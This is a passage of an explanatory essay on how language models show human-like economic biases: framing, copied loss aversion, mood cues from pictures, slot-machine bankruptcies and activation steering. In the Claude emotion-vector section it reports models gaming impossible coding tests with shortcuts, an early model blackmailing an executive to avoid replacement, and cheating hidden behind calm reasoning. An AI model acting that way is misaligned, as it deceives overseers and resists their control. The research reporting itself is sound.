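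Human text also includes statistics textbooks and thousands of papers on how to avoid these mistakes. A model could learn to answer like the person who refuses the coin toss or like the economist who works out what it is worth, and only tests can show which it has learned.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as how to weigh gains against losses, and ten were about beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and each answered every question 100 times.

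One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky and has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second, which is an example of the framing effect.

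The researchers called an answer rational if it fitted expected utility theory and the laws of probability, and human-like if it departed from them in the way people most often do. The table shows the number of questions on which each family's largest model gave mostly one kind of answer.

| Model | Preference questions answered like people (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
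| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across the four families, newer and larger models were significantly more rational about beliefs but significantly less rational about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

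Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate, but they did not test this. The results could also arise because the questions are famous. Textbooks give the right answers to the belief questions, but for the preference questions they mostly describe what people choose. A model that had memorised this literature would therefore answer the belief questions correctly and the preference questions as people do.

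A forecasting task that nobody could have memorised gives some evidence against that explanation. The researchers generated random series of numbers according to the rule

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is a random shock and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who believes that ρ is 0.6 will forecast 30. People tend to make this mistake, expecting a recent rise to last longer than it does, and the three smaller models that took the test did too. The three larger ones forecast the next value about as well as the rule allows. They were not free of the bias, however. Their forecasts five steps ahead showed it, and so did their forecasts of the next value when the prompt described the form of the rule.

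The label "rational" is more debatable for the preference questions. An expected-utility maximiser who likes risk would take the gamble in both parts of Kahneman and Tversky's question, but the researchers counted that answer as neither rational nor human-like. An agent that dislikes losses may also suit an owner who dislikes them. But the owner did not choose the agent's preference, which may change depending on what the agent has just read.

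### Copied loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih summarized the human evidence, which gave loss-aversion coefficients from 1.07 to 1.96, and showed that evidence to two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They offered each model a series of coin tosses, with a gain of $6 or a loss that grew from one toss to the next. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its coefficient is between 6/5 and 6/4, so they recorded the midpoint, 1.35.

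With nothing else in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient averaged 1.09. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion in people. At that level, GPT-4o would need a possible gain of $179 to risk $100 on a coin toss, instead of $109. The full text of the same paper raised the coefficient less, to 1.52, and the abstract of a paper that found almost no loss aversion lowered it to 1.04. Qwen's coefficient varied much less, from 1.05 with that abstract to 1.17 with the one by Brown and colleagues.

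The researchers point out that the paper by Brown and colleagues describes loss aversion as a bias, so a careful reader would take it as a warning. But the researchers' prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model given a paper about how people choose, and told to use nothing else, might reasonably answer as those people would, so some of this copying may come from following the prompt.

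In another of their experiments, without that instruction, the prompt described an invented study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, then offered the model the same coin tosses. Qwen's coefficient was 1.74 after the description of loss-averse people and about 0.93 after the description of gain-seeking people. GPT-4o's coefficients were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the size of the invented study from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference, although a 60–40 split among 43 people can easily arise by chance.

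The models also inferred preferences from choices that revealed none. In one experiment, they were told that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain that choice, but in every session GPT-4o interpreted it in its written explanation as a liking for Tenits. Both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. The effect was about as strong as when they were told of a real preference, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

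The models copied preferences less often when doing so lowered their expected payment. When the prompt reported a real preference, they followed it in 37.5% of sessions if doing so cost nothing on average, and in 17% if it halved the expected payment. Copied preferences should therefore do the most damage when the options are close in value. For example, an agent that reads news stories about nervous investors before choosing between two similar funds could plausibly be affected.

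### Pictures and risky choices

In the currency experiments, the models had at least a weak reason to follow the crowd, since people might know something about Tenits that the prompt left out. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested models with material irrelevant to the decision. He adapted an investment experiment that Kuhnen and Knutson had run with people and gave it to eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

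1. A computer secretly decides whether a stock is good or bad. A good stock pays $10 with a probability of 75% and loses $10 otherwise. For a bad stock, the odds are the other way round.
2. The model sees a picture and describes what past events it brings to mind. The instructions say that the picture has nothing to do with the investment.
3. The model chooses between the stock and a bond that always pays $3.
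4. The model learns what the stock paid, and then estimates the probability that the stock is good.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model has made six choices about the same stock.

If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, the stock pays 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5 dollars on average. That exceeds $3 only if *p* is above 80%. After *k* gains in *n* rounds, the correct probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}$$

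so one gain in one round makes it 75%, and the bond is still the better choice. Two gains in two rounds make it 90%, and the model should switch to the stock.

The pictures ranged from marriage proposals to murder scenes, and ten volunteers rated how positive each one was. Moving from negative to positive pictures raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated probabilities barely moved and stayed close to the correct ones. In one round, a model shown a picture of two basketball stars crying wrote about a championship that the Los Angeles Lakers had lost, then bought the bond.

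Zheng concludes that the models could identify the right choice but still made the wrong one. The order of the questions complicates this slightly, because the models normally gave their probabilities after they had chosen and seen the result, when the picture was further back in the conversation. When he asked for the probability right after the picture, it shifted too, so the pictures can also affect beliefs, at least briefly.

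The picture seems to influence the model's decision through the mood of what the model recalls. Once Zheng accounted for how positive the recalled events were, the picture no longer had a statistically significant effect. When the same picture produced a happier recollection, the model was more likely to buy the stock.

He also changed the models' moods more permanently by training copies of GPT-4o mini on invented news stories about companies, some on good news and some on bad. The copy trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the one trained on bad news 34%. Training on invented restaurant reviews, which have nothing to do with investing, produced a smaller gap in the same direction, 51% after good reviews and 42% after bad ones. A model's risk-taking can therefore depend on text that developers are unlikely to check for financial bias.

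Irrelevant cues, such as a sad news story or the signal colours in Hansen and Lee's herding study, matter more for a market than for one investor, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

### The slot machine

A test of greed needs a situation where wanting more is clearly a mistake. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. Each dollar bet lost ten cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10). A player who wanted the highest expected balance would keep the initial $100 and not bet at all.

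Six models played until they stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. The researchers varied the prompt in 32 ways. Each figure in the table comes from 1,600 games.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, bets of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
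| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Much of this difference follows mechanically from bet size. A player with $100 who bets $10 at a time can't go bankrupt before the tenth round, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. A player who bets the whole $100 has a 70% chance of losing it immediately. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

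Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on three of the models. In one version, every bet was $70, or whatever the model had left. In the other, the model could bet any amount up to $70. Gemini played in every game of both versions, and it went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% with variable bets. It bet less on average when it could choose the amount, about $48 compared with $64, but it went bankrupt more often because it played twice as many rounds. The two GPT models showed the same pattern, although part of their gap arose because they often refused to play at all when the only bet was $70.

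An experiment with Llama suggests that it went bankrupt less because it made large bets than because it kept betting after losing. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the computer set the bet at $70, in 5% when Llama chose a bet once and had to keep it, and in 85% when Llama could choose a new bet every round. After a first loss, it kept playing only 18% of the time when the bet was fixed at $70, but every time when it could change the bet.

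The models' reasoning often mentioned winning back losses, as gamblers do. The researchers use "addiction" only to describe this pattern of behaviour and don't claim that the models crave anything.

### Did the prompt make them greedy?

Some of the prompts told the models to maximise their reward. On the slot machine, models that chose their own bets went bankrupt more often when given this instruction. Continuing to bet was an error even by the instruction's own standard, because stopping maximises the expected balance. This is greed in the sense of overreaching. The instruction made almost no difference in a second game, where the models chose among several losing investments or left with their money. About 19% of those games ended in bankruptcy with or without it.

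Asking the models to set their own target had a much larger effect on the investment game and increased bankruptcies to about 36%. A target helps the program that raises money for a roof, but in 25% to 37% of the games with this prompt, the models raised their targets as they played. Without the prompt, they almost never stated a target that they could raise.

More elaborate prompts generally led to more bankruptcies. When the models chose their own bets on the slot machine, the bankruptcy rate across four of them rose from 11.5% with the plainest prompt to 59% with all five additions. Two of those additions stated the odds and the payout, so the models that went bankrupt with all five had enough information to calculate that the game was a bad bet. Among prompts of equal length, however, those that gave both facts produced somewhat fewer bankruptcies.

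The models may simply have been playing a part. The prompt placed them in a casino, and most characters in stories about casinos gamble. The researchers tested a version of this idea by adding an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. The example significantly increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, and they conclude that imitation explains little of the gap between fixed and chosen bets. But the test can't rule out that the models had already learned from many stories how people behave in casinos, because it only measured whether they copy an example in the prompt.

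All six models were small or old even when the study appeared at a conference in 2026, so the bankruptcy rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle someone's savings.

### Steering a model's bets

On Llama and Gemma, whose internal workings are open to inspection, the researchers also looked for the source of the risky bets. A language model represents its situation at each moment as a long list of numbers. They took the average list from the quarter of rounds in which the model bet most boldly for its balance, and subtracted the average from the most cautious quarter:

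$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cautious}}$$

They then added *cd*, a multiple of the pattern *d*, to the model's internal state *h* just before it placed a bet. Both models bet a larger share of their money as *c* rose, and a smaller share when the researchers removed the pattern. Adding random patterns of the same size did not have this effect.

An internal pattern that raises bets may have nothing to do with emotion. It might represent a belief that the next bet will win, for instance. To connect a pattern with something like fear, researchers have to start by looking for patterns that represent fear.

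### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

They then checked that the vectors detected more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice, with only the dose changing between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study of emotion mechanisms in language models, addresses the same concern by using only input texts without emotion words.

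The most useful experiment for judging economic agents used programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when Claude considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

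To test whether the "desperate" vector caused the cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it, much as Lee and colleagues did with the betting pattern. The model then cheated more often on a set of such tasks. Strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

The results were similar in a test of blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of cases. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

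Removing an agent's fear may make its behavior worse. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. Calm had the opposite effect, although people who talk about "taking emotion out" of decisions tend to treat calm and fearlessness as the same thing.

Anthropic found that the emotion vectors come from the initial training on human text, which is some of the clearest evidence of inheritance. Later training changed how active they were. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it strengthened "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Unlike human moods, the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or writing at that moment. If the model writes a story about a frightened sailor, they reflect the sailor's fear and may return to reflecting the assistant's own situation when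 the story ends.

The company writes that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". It calls the patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. That influence matters to someone who has handed an agent their money, whether or not the agent feels anything. A trading agent that has lost half its capital an hour before a deadline is in a situation where people become desperate, though the researchers did not test Claude on trading.

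Such an agent might give no outward sign. When the researchers strengthened the model's "desperate" vector, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Weakening the "calm" vector produced cheating along with outbursts in capital letters. An owner who checks an agent's explanations for signs of panic would catch only the cheating that came with outbursts. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning. It advises against simply training a model to stop expressing emotion, because the model might learn to hide the emotional pattern instead of losing it.

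### Are newer models less biased?

The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4, one of the eight in the picture study. The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on the older ones, and the newer models' choices followed their stated probabilities more closely. Across all the models, the pictures had the most effect when a model reported low confidence in its estimate.

Those results suggest that better reasoning weakens the bias. Preferences may show the opposite trend, since the larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the 16 psychology questions. Both trends could be real. A model that reasons better will more often notice that a picture is irrelevant or that a bet loses money. But it can't work out by reasoning alone how much its owner minds losing $100, so it may keep relying on what people usually say.

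However, the models in the psychology study date from 2024 or earlier, and those in the loss-aversion study are nearly as old. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. The best models of late 2026 would surely calculate that the slot machine is a losing game. They would be less certain to do the calculation in the middle of a long task when the prompt told them to aim high.

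### Which corrections work?

Telling a model to be rational helps a little. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3% on the preference questions and 3.3% on the belief questions. On three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not help. A summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29%. The researchers attribute the drop to too much information, but it would also be expected if models copy whatever behaviour the prompt describes.

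Explaining the rational choice for the specific task worked better. Lee and colleagues told five models that the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. When the models chose their own bets, up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the advice. However, someone has to work out the best choice before giving this advice, which leaves little need for an agent to make it.

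Presenting choices differently can make an agent copy people less without giving away the answer. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o respond to all the coin tosses at once instead of one by one, it copied the people in the invented study only on the toss with equal gain and loss, where copying them lost nothing on average.

Another option is to have the model estimate the probability and let ordinary code make the choice. In the picture experiment, telling a model to choose according to its last probability estimate did not close the gap between its estimates and its choices. But Zheng calculated that the models would have earned significantly more if their choices had strictly followed those estimates. A single line of code could ensure this by buying the stock whenever the stated probability is above 80%. The developer should ask for the estimate before showing the model any pictures,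 since an estimate given right after a picture can shift too.

This turns part of a language-model agent back into an explicit maximiser. The approach suits choices that depend on one or two numbers, such as whether to buy a stock or when to stop gambling. It is much harder to apply to an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email, because every sentence the agent writes is a choice and nobody has a formula for scoring those choices.
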